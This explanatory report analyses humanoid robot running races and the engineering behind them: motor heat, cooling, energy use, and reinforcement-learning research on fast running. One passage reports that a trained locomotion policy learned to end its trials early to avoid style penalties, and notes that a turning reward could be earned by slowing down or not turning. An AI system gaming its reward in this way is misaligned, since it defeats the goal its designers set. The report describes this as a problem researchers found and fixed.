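De wrote that basic air cooling could not remove 150 W from the knee continuously. In a reply to readers, Katz said that a motor loses about 10 to 20 watts per square metre for each degree that its surface is hotter than still air, and two to four times as much in a good airflow. A casing 130 mm across and 60 mm long has a surface of about 0.05 m². By those figures, it would have to be 150 to 300 °C hotter than still air to lose 150 W, which is far too hot for a motor. In a good airflow, the difference would be 38 to 150 °C.

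De is therefore right about still air, but a robot running at 7 m/s is also cooled by the air flowing past it. With fins or fans, a well-designed air-cooled knee might just have been able to dissipate 150 W. At the 300 W that walking gears produce, the casing would be 75 °C above the air temperature even with the most favourable figure, and the windings would be hotter still.

Water removes the heat much more easily. If Honor's whole flow of about four litres a minute passed through one knee motor, it would carry away 150 W while warming by only 0.5 °C. De quotes Honor as saying that each of the four main leg motors has its own cooling circuit, so a quarter of the flow is a fairer assumption, and the water would then warm by about 2 °C.

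Without a radiator, though, heat from the two knees alone would warm two litres of water by about 108 °C over the race, so a tank of that size on the robot's back would not be enough.

### How the estimates compare with real machines

At 400 W, Lightning would have used about 336 watt-hours (Wh) over the race. If its batteries stored 200 Wh per kilogram, a single 1.7 kg pack would have been enough. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the robot had two batteries, so it may have used more.

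Measurements from earlier robots also suggest that 400 W is too low. *Design Principles for Energy-Efficient Legged Locomotion and Implementation on the MIT Cheetah* (Seok, Wang and colleagues, 2015) reports that a 33 kg four-legged robot running at 6 m/s drew 973 W from its battery, 76% of which became heat in the motors.

To compare robots of different sizes, engineers divide power by weight times speed. The result, called the cost of transport, was 0.5 for the MIT Cheetah. Lightning's mass is unpublished, but if it weighs 50 kg, De's estimate of 400 W at 7 m/s gives a cost of transport of only 0.12. The Cheetah's mechanical work alone accounted for about that much, whereas De's estimate has to cover both mechanical work and motor heat.

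De's experience with commercial robots also supports this. As chief technology officer of Ghost Robotics, De gave a talk, *Operating at force, power, and thermal limits in electrically-actuated commercial legged robots* (2021), that put the cost of transport of the company's 43 kg four-legged robot between 0.46 and 0.8, depending on the terrain. Computers and other electronics used only about 30 W, so including them in De's figure for Lightning would not close the gap.

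Some of the difference may be real. The Cheetah used low gearing, which makes motors run hotter, and a two-legged robot built for one steady pace could be more efficient. But a 50 kg Lightning with the Cheetah's cost of transport would need about 1,700 W, more than four times De's estimate, and would use 1,440 Wh over the race.

The figure for heat in the knee, by contrast, may be too high for the motor De chose. To give off 150 W continuously, an ILM115x25 would have to produce 10.7 Nm, 84% of its peak torque. With 45:1 gearing, that would be about 480 Nm at the joint, more than the 400 Nm peak that Honor has claimed for Lightning. Even at a constant 400 Nm, the law gives only 104 W of heat. Hot windings and friction in the gears would add to this, but the knee also rests between pushes, which would lower the average.

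The stand-in motor's size matters too, because it is at the small end of De's own range. Under Katz's scaling rules, a motor of the same length but 150 mm across would produce the same torque with less than half the heat of one 115 mm across. The larger rotor would lower the best gear ratio. The stand-in would also need a different winding or a higher voltage to spin fast enough. If Lightning's leg turns 60 degrees in 0.14 seconds, a hip motor with 45:1 gears has to spin at about 3,200 revolutions per minute, but the stand-in's data sheet gives a maximum of 2,400 at 48 volts.

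The true heat could therefore be half or twice De's figures. If it was half, good air cooling might have been enough, with liquid cooling helpful but not necessary. If it was twice, liquid cooling would have been close to essential. The claim that Lightning could not have held its pace without liquid cooling is plausible, but the model alone is not enough to prove it.

The best gear ratio is also uncertain because De's article does not mention several losses that grow with the ratio. Including them would probably bring the best ratio below 45:1. Seok and colleagues warned that high gearing increases friction and the energy lost at each footfall, and may limit how well the robot can control its legs. Friction also reduces the energy a motor can recover when it slows the leg and acts as a generator to recharge the battery.

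### Why ordinary motors could be enough

These doubts affect De's individual figures more than the broader conclusion that Honor did not need a new kind of motor. If Lightning did draw 1,700 W and used four batteries, the most the rules allowed without a penalty for changes, each battery would need about 1.8 kg of cells to supply its share of the energy for the race. If 76% of the power became heat, as in the Cheetah, four litres of water a minute would carry it away while warming by less than 5 °C. The radiator would then have to shed about 1,300 W, as much as a small electric heater gives out, which is hard to engineer but requires no new physics.

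There is also little evidence that a dramatically better motor was available. Katz compared motors by the force they produce for their mass and heat. Most of TQ's motors scored between 11 and 15, and a motor of a different design, with ten times the mass of TQ's largest, scored about 14. Katz found that the arrangement of magnets and coils generally made little difference. Honor could have built a somewhat better motor than its rivals, but larger motors, suitable gears and better cooling are enough to explain a large advantage.

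The American company Apptronik had already tried liquid cooling in a few prototype humanoids, though to De's knowledge its main robot, Apollo, does not use it. De called the technique "definitely not a commodity". Getting it to work in a leg that hits the ground thousands of times may have been a large part of Honor's achievement.

The model describes steady running on level ground, but the Beijing course climbed 100 m in total. That climb adds only about 14 Wh to the energy a 50 kg robot needs for the race. However, holding 7 m/s on an 8% slope would take an extra 275 W, so the motors would heat up faster unless the robot slowed down.

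De also assumes that every step succeeds. The calculation leaves out bends, stumbles, changes of surface and the software that handles them, so its power and heat estimates don't show whether a robot can stay upright.

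## Laboratory experiments on running control

A race tests the whole robot, so it is hard to tell from the result whether a robot did well because of its software or its motors. Researchers can isolate the effect of software in simulation by replacing one part of the running policy, keeping everything else the same and measuring the difference. Several groups published such experiments between September 2025 and October 2026. They made most of their comparisons in simulation, and their tests on real robots were short.

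### Cassie's 5 km

In 2021 Cassie, a two-legged robot from Oregon State University, ran 5 km around the campus on one battery charge. The university's *Cassie the robot* calls it the first two-legged robot to control an outdoor running gait with machine learning. Cassie is little more than a pair of legs, with knees that bend like an ostrich's, so it does not count as a humanoid.

Cassie took 53 minutes and 3 seconds to run 5 kilometres, including about six and a half minutes for resets after two falls. While running, it averaged about 1.8 metres per second (m/s). An overheated computer caused one fall. The other happened when the engineer steering Cassie tried to take a turn too fast, according to Freethink's *Bipedal robot completes 5K after learning to run*. Heat and steering problems would also stop robots in Beijing. Crowe (2021), in *Watch a Cassie bipedal robot complete a 5K*, thought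 the run was less impressive than the parkour of Boston Dynamics' Atlas, but Atlas performed short routines, while Cassie had to keep going for most of an hour.

The same laboratory then attempted a 100-metre speed record with Cassie in May 2022, as described in *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running* (Crowley, Dao and colleagues, 2025). Cassie fell in two early trials because of operator error but completed three later ones, the fastest in 24.37 seconds, an average of 4.10 m/s. In simulation, the same control policy could run at 5 m/s without falling, but the real robot could not. This difference, which engineers call the "sim-to-real gap", is a good reason not to treat a simulated speed as an achievement.

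The team searched in simulation for the most efficient gait at each speed. The best gaits used long, infrequent steps with more time in the air, although the team had expected fast running to need rapid steps. Taking fewer steps leaves more time for each push, so the foot does not have to push as hard. Above 4 m/s, the best gaits used quicker steps as well.

Cassie's running policy could not stand still, so the team trained a second policy for the start and finish. Switching to it at an arbitrary moment worked less than 10% of the time. Waiting until one foot was at its highest point raised the success rate to about two in three, because the robot could then place that foot to absorb its momentum. After a small change to the speed command, Cassie stopped safely every time in more than 20 trials.

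### How engineers train a running policy

Training now takes hours on a few computers. Huang and colleagues simulated 32,768 robots at once on eight graphics processors for about 15 hours. Each robot had up to 20 seconds to follow a speed command before starting again. Early in training, most of them fell.

After each round, the training algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward it had predicted. It then adjusts the network to make the better-than-expected actions more likely. It limits the size of each adjustment because a large one could ruin a gait that already works.

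The reward is a sum of many terms. Huang and colleagues gave the most weight to matching the commanded speed. They subtracted points for high motor power, torque near the motors' limits, sliding feet, feet too close together, and any body part other than the feet touching the ground. A fall ends the trial, so the robot receives no further reward.

Huang and colleagues found that when the score for a robot's running style could fall below zero, the policy learned to end its trials early, because a short trial collected fewer penalties than a long one. They changed the score so that it was never negative.

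A simulated robot is never an exact copy of the real one, so engineers train the policy on many slightly different versions to give it a better chance of coping with the real machine. Huang and colleagues varied the friction and the motors' properties, changed the body's mass by up to 5 kg and moved its centre of mass by up to 5 cm. They delayed the motors' response by up to 20 milliseconds, during which a robot running at 7 m/s travels 14 cm. Every five to ten seconds they also shoved the robot, changing its speed by up to 1 m/s.

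Many teams add a reward for moving like a person. They record human runners and fit the recordings to the robot's proportions. A second network learns to tell the robot's movements from the human ones, and the policy receives a higher reward when that network classifies its movements as human. Huang and colleagues used 268 seconds of recordings and gave this reward a weight of 0.2, against 0.8 for all the others.

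They then ran the finished policy in a second simulator, Gazebo, using the robot's own control software. A policy that relied on a quirk of the first simulator would probably have failed there. After this test, they copied the policy to the real robot without further training.

### Three problems above 4 m/s

Huang and colleagues work at Tsinghua University and at Noetix, whose N2 came second in the 2025 half marathon. They published their paper in October 2026, six months after Lightning's win. They identify three weaknesses in the usual training methods and propose a fix for each. The first two weaknesses become serious above about 4 m/s.

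At that speed, the shock of each landing dominates the sensor readings. The policy needs information about what happened just before to tell a stumble from an ordinary landing. A simple network receives the last ten sets of readings as one list of 630 numbers and has to learn how they relate in time.

Huang and colleagues replaced this arrangement with an attention-based encoder, a small version of the design used in language models. The encoder converts each set of readings into a code of 128 numbers, compares it with earlier codes and gives more weight to the most important moments. It then averages the results into a summary. The policy combines this summary with the latest readings and the speed command to choose the joint angles. Ten sets of readings cover 0.2 seconds, and using anything from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds made almost no difference.

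Turning is also difficult because a running robot's torso twists left and right with every stride, even on a straight road. Engineers usually reward a robot for rotating at the commanded rate, but its measured rotation combines the turn and the twist. A policy can therefore get more reward by slowing down to reduce the twist, or by not making the turn.

Huang and colleagues rewarded the direction in which the body was travelling. That direction changes slowly, because the sideways forces from left and right steps largely cancel out. With the published settings, the reward is:

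r = exp(−e ÷ 0.49) − 0.1 × e

Here e = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the robot's direction of travel and its target direction. The reward is 1 when the robot is exactly on course, 0.97 when it is 10 degrees off, 0.75 at 30 degrees and 0.03 at 90 degrees. The subtracted term helps most at the start of training, when a robot may be so far off course that a small correction barely changes the first term. Below 2 m/s, where the twist is less of a problem, the team kept the usual reward.

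The remaining weakness is in the style score. A single scoring network trained on recordings of standing, turning on the spot, walking and running can only measure whether a movement resembles any of them, so a robot commanded to turn on the spot can get a good style score by standing still. Huang and colleagues trained four scoring networks, one for each skill, and used only the one that matched the command.

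This last remedy has less to do with speed than the other two. In simulation, a robot trained with one shared scoring network turned on the spot at 0.08 radians per second when commanded to turn at 0.6, and kept both feet on the ground 97% of the time. With separate networks it turned at 0.59, but a robot on a road course would gain little from turning better on the spot. Both versions could run, although separate networks brought the running gait 18% closer to the human recordings.

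### What each change did in simulation

The team removed the remedies one at a time to find out what each contributed. For the encoder, they trained policies with commands of up to 5.5 m/s and then tested them in Gazebo with a command of 6.5 m/s.

The simple network levelled off near 6.0 m/s, while the attention-based policy reached the commanded speed. Policies using LSTM and GRU, two older kinds of network that carry a memory forward from one moment to the next, also reached it, as did an earlier locomotion design called HIM. Attention was therefore not necessary for running fast in a straight line. Any of several methods for tracking recent events was enough to gain about 8% over the simple network. The attention-based policy had 3.6% fewer parameters than the simple network, so network size does not explain the gain.

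The differences between the designs were much clearer in turns. The team commanded each policy to run at 6.5 m/s while turning at 0.35 radians per second. A robot that followed the command exactly would run in a circle with a radius of 6.5 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 18.6 m. All the results in the table come from simulation.

| Encoder | What the turning reward measured | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Direction of travel | 24.2 m |
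| LSTM | Direction of travel | about 44 m |
| GRU | Direction of travel | about 53 m |
| HIM | Direction of travel | The robot fell |
| Attention | Rate of rotation | 146.7 m |

The bends of a standard 400 m running track have an inner radius of about 36.5 m. Under this command, only the attention-based policy with the new reward turned tightly enough to follow them. The other policies might have done so with a stronger turning command, but the published test did not include one.

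Changing the reward made by far the largest difference. With the same network and the usual reward, the robot ran just as fast but needed a turning circle six times as wide, a fault that a straight 100 m sprint would not have revealed.

The successful policy also learned to lean. A runner on a bend has to lean inward to avoid toppling outward, and the angle φ needed for balance follows from the speed v, the radius R and gravity g:

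tan φ = v² ÷ (R × g) = 6.5² ÷ (24.2 × 9.81) ≈ 0.18

That is about 10 degrees, and the simulated robot leaned about 13 degrees. No term in the reward was for leaning, and one term rewarded an upright torso. The robot leaned because the policy could not otherwise have earned the reward for direction.

It kept this up for 15 laps, or about 2.3 km, and the centre of its circle drifted by an average of 1.7 m a lap. This is good evidence of steady control. The published simulation settings don't include motor heating or wear on parts, so the run is only weak evidence of endurance.

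### The timed sprint

The 1.8 m robot ran 100 m in 14 seconds on an athletics track, an average of 7.14 m/s. The team measured the distance with a tape and took the time from video frames. The commanded speed was 7.0 m/s, which would give a time of 14.3 seconds, so the true average may be slightly lower if the team rounded to the nearest second.

The sprint used a lightened 60 kg version of the robot. The simulations and the other tests on the real machine used a 70 kg version with the same motors. The heavier robot ran stably when commanded to run at 6.5 m/s, but the team did not measure its actual speed. It also leaned more than 25 degrees in corners at a commanded speed of 5.5 m/s. Huang and colleagues published no turning radius for the real robot, so the comparison between encoders still depends on the simulator.

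A second real robot, 1.36 m tall and weighing 40 kg, was trained by the same method and took 22 seconds over the same distance, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of the body. The taller robot was 1.57 times as fast but only 1.32 times as tall, so longer legs alone probably do not explain the difference. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller robot's lower speed to its smaller actuators.

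Both robots had reached the limits of their motors. At the highest speed tested on hardware, the main hip and knee joints were working at about 99% of their maximum torque. When the team raised those limits in simulation, the robot ran faster. Better training had brought both robots close to the top speed their hardware allowed, so running faster would require stronger motors or a lighter robot.

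Running so close to the limit also leaves little torque for recovering from a mistake. The team gave the simulated robot the strongest shoves used in training, 50 backward and 50 sideways at each speed. It recovered every time at 5.5 m/s, but at 6.5 m/s it recovered from 56% of the backward shoves and 72% of the sideways ones.

Reserve torque matters more over the 10,000 or more steps of a half marathon than over the 50 or so of a sprint. Honor claims a peak torque of 400 Nm for Lightning, compared with 330 Nm for the Noetix robot. The extra torque may have made Lightning more reliable as well as faster, but its weight is unpublished, so its actual reserve is unknown.

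### One robot, three controllers

Three other projects all used real Unitree G1 robots, so comparing their results shows more about software than comparing robots from different makers would.

The oldest, *Chasing Stability* from September 2025, combined reinforcement learning with control theory. Its developers, at the California Institute of Technology, first used a physical model to calculate running motions for speeds from 1.1 to 3.0 m/s, without any human recordings. They then trained a policy to follow those motions. A single number, V, measures how far the robot's positions and speeds are from the plan. Training rewards a small V, and also penalises the policy whenever it breaks this condition:

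dV/dt ≤ −λV

The condition requires V to shrink at a rate of at least λ times its current value. If λ were 2 per second, V would have to fall to 37% of its starting value or less within half a second. Control theorists call this kind of measure a control Lyapunov function. Using it in training teaches the policy both to follow its gait and to return to that gait after a disturbance.

The real G1 ran at about 2.2 m/s on a treadmill while people threw balls at it and sent wooden planks towards its feet. It recovered from all six disturbances that the team pictured. These were chosen examples, so they do not give a recovery rate, but staying on a narrow treadmill after being hit requires good control. In simulation, the robot followed the planned motion up to 1.7 times less accurately when the team planned it without accounting for forces.

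In March 2026 Olkin and colleagues, largely the same group, wrote that this earlier controller overheated quickly and had few outdoor trials. For their new version, they took a single stride from a recording of a person running, corrected it to obey the robot's physics, and adjusted the step length to produce gaits from 1.2 to 3.6 m/s. The G1 reached 3.3 m/s on a treadmill and, in a separate test, ran more than 250 m on outdoor pavements without stopping.

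At high speed, correcting the stride improved speed tracking more than the control-theory reward did. In simulated tests at 3.2 m/s, policies trained on the corrected motion, with a reward for matching the commanded speed, missed that speed by less than 0.1 m/s on average, with or without the control-theory reward. Policies trained on the uncorrected recording missed it by 0.25 to 0.48 m/s. The control-theory reward was more useful at 1.4 m/s, where it roughly halved the error.

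Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPRINT*, made the same model of robot run much faster. They had only 14 seconds of recorded human movement, none faster than 3.4 m/s. To exceed that speed, they described each joint's movement as a sum of repeating waves, much as a musical note is a basic tone plus its overtones. A network learned how these waves change with stride rate, then generated movements for faster running than any in the recordings. The running policy added small corrections to keep the robot balanced.

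In simulation, this method averaged 5.96 m/s, compared with 4.8 m/s for the best of three alternatives. Raising the commanded speed gradually during training was essential. A policy trained on the full range of speeds from the start reached only 4.48 m/s.

The real G1 averaged 5.91 m/s when commanded to run at 6 m/s. Wei and colleagues do not give the distance or explain how they measured the speed, so the figure is less reliable than one from a timed 100 m run. It is well above the 4.1 m/s that a G1 averaged when Inami and colleagues raced it over 100 m in August 2026. Wei's robot may have run only a short burst, which could explain the difference, since heat limited Inami's robot before the finish.

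### Running without human recordings

In *GaitSpan*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with a policy that could already walk at up to 1 m/s. Without changing the policy, they also ran it with a faster internal clock, which produced quicker versions of the same leg movements. They trained a new network to blend these versions for each commanded speed and add corrections. They also rewarded spring-like compression and rebound in the simulated legs.

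Used alone, faster rhythms produced little time in the air, and the spring reward made the robot bounce but fail to match the highest commanded speeds. Together they worked in simulation on five robot configurations, at commanded speeds of up to 2.5 m/s. A half marathon at that speed takes 2 hours and 21 minutes, so *GaitSpan* is more about the change from walking to running than about racing at Lightning's pace. Videos show a robot running outdoors under the policy, but Lin and colleagues published no measured speed for a real robot.

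The table compares the five recent projects' results on real machines. The speeds and distances for Olkin and colleagues come from separate tests, and a dash marks a missing measurement.

| Work | Robot | Human recordings used | Speed on a real robot | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chasing Stability* | Unitree G1 | None | about 2.2 m/s | – |
| Olkin and colleagues | Unitree G1 | One stride | 3.3 m/s | over 250 m |
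| Wei and colleagues | Unitree G1 | 14 seconds | 5.91 m/s | – |
| Lin and colleagues | Unitree and Booster robots | None | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.8 m Noetix robot | 268 seconds | 7.14 m/s | 100 m |

The evidence is mixed on whether a human-like gait helps. When Wei and colleagues removed the reward for following human movement, the simulated robot ran slightly faster, at 6.06 m/s, but its gait looked much less human. Lin and colleagues found that a policy trained on human recordings used more energy than their own at low and medium speeds, and made the robot leave the ground even when it should have been walking. In simulations by Inami and colleagues, however, using human recordings made the hip motors reach their torque limit less often.

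A robot does not need to copy people to run fast, but copying them may reduce the strain on its motors. That could be decisive in a half marathon, even if it is barely noticeable in a sprint. Honor modelled Lightning's legs on those of athletes, but has not disclosed whether the robot's software learned from recordings of athletes.

### How far the results apply to Lightning

The three projects that measured a real G1's speed are the best evidence that software alone can make a robot much faster. Their reported speeds rose from about 2.2 to 5.9 m/s between September 2025 and May 2026, a factor of 2.7. The winning speed in Beijing rose by a factor of 3.2 over a similar period. But the 2.7 figure overstates the later projects' improvement, because the California group was aiming for accurate control on a narrow treadmill, not a speed record.

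The Noetix results, by contrast, suggest that better training adds little once a policy uses all the torque the motors can supply. To run at 7 m/s, a robot needs both a good policy and a strong body, and Lightning's time alone does not show which of the two Honor found harder to develop.

Distance is a larger obstacle to applying these results. The longest measured run in the five recent projects was just over 250 m, about 1.2% of a half marathon. Cassie ran 5 km in 2021, much farther than any robot in these projects.

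No known paper describes Lightning's controller. Inami and colleagues reviewed earlier work on running robots, but their only source on a half marathon winner is a magazine article about its hardware. Any link between these experiments and Lightning is therefore an inference from shared physics. At 7 m/s, Lightning's landings must also have shaken its sensors, and its torso must have twisted with every stride. Honor may have handled this much as Huang and colleagues did, or found another solution.

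Lightning could even have left the cornering problem unsolved and slowed down for bends. If it had slowed to 4 m/s for 30 m at each of 20 turns, each turn would have added about 3.2 seconds, for a total of 64 seconds, or only 2% of its winning time. A robot that cornered badly could still have won in under 52 minutes, as long as it ran fast enough on the straights and didn't fall.

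## Later track races and which teams improved

Honor did not race in 2025, so the drop in the winning half marathon time from 2:40:42 to 50:26 measures how much faster the best robot in the field became, not how much one team improved. Of the six 2025 finishers, only one has a published time for both races that can be used to measure its improvement.

That finisher is Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center (X-Humanoid). It finished in 1:15 in 2026, averaging 2.14 times its 2025 speed, so the winning speed would have more than doubled even without Honor. Honor's winning robot, Lightning, was 1.49 times as fast as Tiangong Ultra, which made the winning speed about 3.2 times that of 2025.

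Some of X-Humanoid's gain came from a new robot. Beihang University, whose students raced the same model, calls it the Tiangong Ultra 2026. But the 2025 version was already tailor-made for the event, unlike many of its rivals, according to Fortune, so a switch from a general-purpose robot to a specialised one can't alone explain how X-Humanoid doubled its speed.

### Four races, maker by maker

The World Humanoid Robot Games of August 2025 and August 2026 add two more points of comparison. The table gives half marathon times for the April races and 100 m times for the Games. A dash marks a result missing from the published reports.

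| Maker or team | April 2025, half marathon | August 2025, 100 m | April 2026, half marathon | August 2026, 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Humanoid | 2:40:42 | 26.9 s (calculated) | 1:15 | 8.64 s |
| Noetix | 3:37 | – | – | – |
| DroidUp | 4:50 | – | – | – |
| Shanghai Banxing | 5:27:19 | – | – | – |
| Unitree | A customer's G1 fell at the start | 22.08 s | Two H1s finished, no times | 12.41 s (heat) |
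| Honor | Did not race | Did not race | 50:26 | 8.83 s |
| Beihang University | – | – | Finished, no time | – |

Reports name only about ten of the 47 teams that finished the 2026 half marathon, so Noetix, DroidUp and Banxing could each have finished without being named. Noetix has made progress elsewhere. Its engineers and Tsinghua University ran a 1.8 m robot over 100 m in 14 seconds. But that robot is much larger than the N2 that came second in 2025, and a sprint is a poor guide to half marathon time. DroidUp has no later race time to compare.

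Beihang's student team improved by changing robots. The students confirmed their entry in March 2026, at most seven weeks before the race, and adapted X-Humanoid's robot body and training software instead of building their own. They dealt with overheating motors and an unstable gait during the race, but they finished.

X-Humanoid shared its technology even more widely in August. Wang Haihua, its deputy general manager, told Beijing Youth Daily that the company had worked with more than 30 universities, research institutes and companies to enter over 60 teams with nearly 200 robots. Counting teams by name therefore overstates how many separate designs became faster.

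### The 21.50-second sprint of 2025

Most accounts give the winning 100 m time at the first Games as 21.50 seconds, but the winning robot did not run that fast.

Yu (2025), in *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing*, reported that two remote-controlled Unitree H1 robots finished the final in 22.08 and 24.53 seconds, and that Tiangong Ultra won with 21.50. The rules multiplied the times of autonomous robots by 0.8. Oitzman (2025), in *Inaugural World Humanoid Robot Games step into the spotlight*, adds that the winner was physically third across the line. A robot that had really run 21.50 would have been first, so this must be the adjusted time:

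21.50 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 26.9 s

That places Tiangong Ultra behind both H1s, as Oitzman described.

With the correction, X-Humanoid improved more than the usual comparison implies. Its 100 m time fell from 26.9 seconds to a winning 8.64 in August 2026, so its average speed rose by a factor of 3.1, compared with 2.5 if the starting time is taken as 21.50 seconds. This is the best before-and-after measurement for any team in these races, because the maker, distance and building were the same and the robot navigated by itself both times.

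Unitree was the stronger maker on the track in 2025. Its H1 won the 400 m in 1:28.03 and the 1500 m in 6:34.40, both under manual control. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said the company used a remote controller to get the most out of the robot (Qiao, 2025, *Unitree, Beijing Android Center Shine at First 'Robot Olympics'*). Tiangong Ultra came second in the 1500 m without a remote controller.

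An operator of another Unitree H1 told 环球网, in *春晚扭秧歌机器人在机器人运动会上夺得1500米冠军*, that the company had not specially modified the robot. It was the same model that had danced in China's Spring Festival television gala. Operators followed their robots on foot, and this H1 collided with an operator from another team and finished tens of seconds slower than its best time.

Practice alone could also make a robot faster. Chen Chunyu, head of research and development at the start-up Magiclab, told Qiao that two to three weeks of preparation had added about 1 m/s to the top speed of the company's sprinting robot.

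### Faster times in August 2026

The second Games drew 666 teams, up from 280. Organisers now required every robot to run autonomously after the start, except in the obstacle races, and cut the time limits to 1 minute for the 100 m, 5 minutes for the 400 m and 15 minutes for the 1500 m, according to IT之家's *荣耀机器人闪电百米跑出9秒32，打破人类记录* (2026).

X-Humanoid won at all three distances. In the table, the Unitree times are the fastest by any robot in the 2025 finals, before adjustment.

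| Distance | Unitree H1, 2025 | Tiangong Ultra, 2026 | Lightning, 2026 | Tiangong Ultra's average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 22.08 s | 8.64 s | 8.83 s | 11.6 m/s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 39.45 s | 10.5 m/s |
| 1500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 2:30 | 10.6 m/s |

The 8.64-second time comes from 新华网's *8秒64，机器人“百米飞人赛”实现突破* (2026), and Tiangong Ultra's 1500 m time comes from People's Daily Online's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). Oitzman gives the H1's times over 400 m and 1500 m. Lightning's 8.83 seconds comes from 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人闪电百米大战跑出8秒83，刷新可靠性上限* (2026), a short item that also promotes Honor's next phone. According to Caijing, X-Humanoid teams came first and second in the 100 m final. The third-placed team's name included Shandian, Lightning's Chinese name, so it was probably Honor's team.

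Less than two seconds separated the first four teams in the 400 m. *38.15秒，天工Ultra夺得人形机器人400米赛跑大型组冠军！* (张, 2026) lists Honor teams second and fourth, in 39.45 and 40.08 seconds, and a team called Jinghong Dongli third, in 39.66.

The sprint had repeated rounds, which made it more informative than a single race. In the first round, three teams using Tiangong robots recorded 9.39, 9.34 and 9.32 seconds, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026). These times are within 1% of each other, so X-Humanoid could evidently build several robots that performed alike. Honor's three medallists in the April half marathon were about 5% apart, though small differences have more time to accumulate over 21 km of road.

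Both robots then got faster within days. Tiangong Ultra ran 8.86 seconds in the semifinal and 8.64 in the final. Lightning ran 9.47 in its opening race, according to humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra clocks 9.39 seconds in 100 metre sprint*, then 8.94 and 8.83. Four days is very little time to develop stronger motors, so the teams had probably retuned the software or raised a speed limit they had set cautiously for the early rounds. Half marathon teams had no second round to make such changes, so some of their robots may have been capable of faster times than they ran in April.

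Guo Yijie, an X-Humanoid engineer, told Global Times that Tiangong Ultra accelerated more slowly than Lightning but had a higher top speed, which let it overtake in the second half of the race. Acceleration matters a great deal over 100 m. In a test before its first race, Lightning ran 9.32 seconds with a peak of 14.5 m/s, according to IT之家. If it accelerated evenly and then held that speed, it spent about 4.8 seconds accelerating, more than half its total time. The operators' reactions mattered too. In the final, Lightning finished 0.19 seconds behind the winner, a gap that could be explained by an operator giving the start command a fifth of a second late.

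Unitree also became faster, though it fell behind the leaders. According to humanoid.guide, a Unitree robot came third in the opening heat in 12.41 seconds. Its average speed was about 1.8 times that of the company's best robot in the 2025 final, which took 22.08 seconds. The site does not name the model, but Global Times reported earlier that month that Unitree had unveiled a new humanoid with a top speed of 12.66 m/s, so a new body may again explain part of the gain.

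The 1500 m is the closest of these races to a half marathon. Tiangong Ultra's average speed was slightly higher over 1500 m than over 400 m, because the standing start took up a smaller share of the race. For human world records, the average speed is about 22% lower over 1500 m than over 400 m. Neither heat nor falling battery voltage had noticeably slowed the robot after 2 minutes and 21 seconds.

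The bends may have limited its speed instead. Inami and colleagues give a radius of 26.5 m for their lane on the indoor oval, against about 36.5 m on the inside of a standard outdoor track. At 10.5 m/s, the lean needed for balance in their lane is:

tan φ = 10.5² ÷ (26.5 × 9.81) ≈ 0.42

This is about 23 degrees, compared with 17 on the standard bend. Tiangong Omni, a smaller X-Humanoid robot, took the bends in a deep crouch with its arms out in front. Han Gang, the centre's motion-control specialist, told Beijing News that the robot had learned this posture in simulation.

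The robots were much slower in the relay. According to Beijing Youth Daily, X-Humanoid's team won the 4 × 100 m in 2:20.79, an average of 35 seconds a leg. The company's best robot could run 100 m in under nine seconds. The organisers had removed the baton, but each robot still had to meet the next within a 30 m zone without a human steering either of them, and few teams completed the race.

After the 100 m final, the champion and several other robots crashed into a padded barrier. The Associated Press's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) describes sparks, staff with fire extinguishers, and stretchers for almost all the runners. Honor's robot stayed on its feet, according to 凤凰网科技. A robot can set a 100 m record even if it crashes just after the finish line, so the record doesn't show that it could last a half marathon.

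### Changes to the robots after April

Honor increased Lightning's effective leg length from 0.95 to 1.05 m for the Games. Gao Shiming, who leads perception work for Honor's robots, said it also had a new thigh-to-shin ratio, a lighter structure, and joints with more torque and a quicker response. Gao put Lightning's running speed in the half marathon at 7 to 8 m/s.

Longer legs account for only part of the increase. With the same step rate and leg angles, the extra 10 cm would make the robot 10.5% faster, but Lightning averaged 10 m/s over 1500 m, 43% faster than in its winning half marathon. The other changes and the shorter distance must explain the remaining 30%. A robot can run its motors much harder for two and a half minutes than for 50.

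Honor also changed how the robot navigated. For the 100 m, the robot relied on cameras alone, including a new one at the hip, the part of the body that swings least. Inami and colleagues mounted their camera on the head, where it rolled by 2 to 3 degrees as the robot ran, so they had to rotate every image to compensate. For the 400 m, Honor added a ranging sensor to Lightning's head to keep it on course over the whole lap.

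Honor developed the liquid cooling jointly with Lens Technology, a Chinese manufacturer, according to 凤凰网科技's *荣耀机器人“闪电”百米8.94秒再破人类纪录，“元气仔”包揽小型组前四* (2026). If the same is true of the April version, Honor's claim in its recruiting notice that it developed everything in-house was too broad.

X-Humanoid has disclosed less about Tiangong Ultra. People's Daily Online quotes Han as saying that the team used 300 Nm joints in 2025 and that stronger ones had since become common across the industry. Han also credited lighter and stronger materials, better motion control, and batteries that can deliver more power at once, but did not give the new joints' torque or say which change mattered most. IT之家's *38.15秒跑完400米，天工队夺得本届人形机器人运动会首金* (2026) gives the robot's current weight as 52 kg, about 3 kg less than the maker's figure for 2025. That 5% reduction helps, but it accounts for little of the tripling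 in sprint speed.

### How a commercial robot compared

Inami and colleagues, from the Japanese company GMO Internet Group and its robotics subsidiary, entered a Unitree G1 with an extra computer, a different camera and metal cooling plates. These added 1.5 kg to the 35 kg robot, and the team kept the standard motors. Their results are a useful baseline for what good software could do with a general-purpose body.

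| Race | G1's time | Winning time in the same class | G1's final result | Peak temperature of the motor electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m, small class | 24.3 s | 11.98 s | 13th of 74 | 123 °C |
| 400 m, small class | 1:55.93 | 45.66 s | Fell in the semifinal | 106 °C |
| 1500 m, open class | 7:43.89 | 2:21.64 | 7th of 35 | 119 °C |

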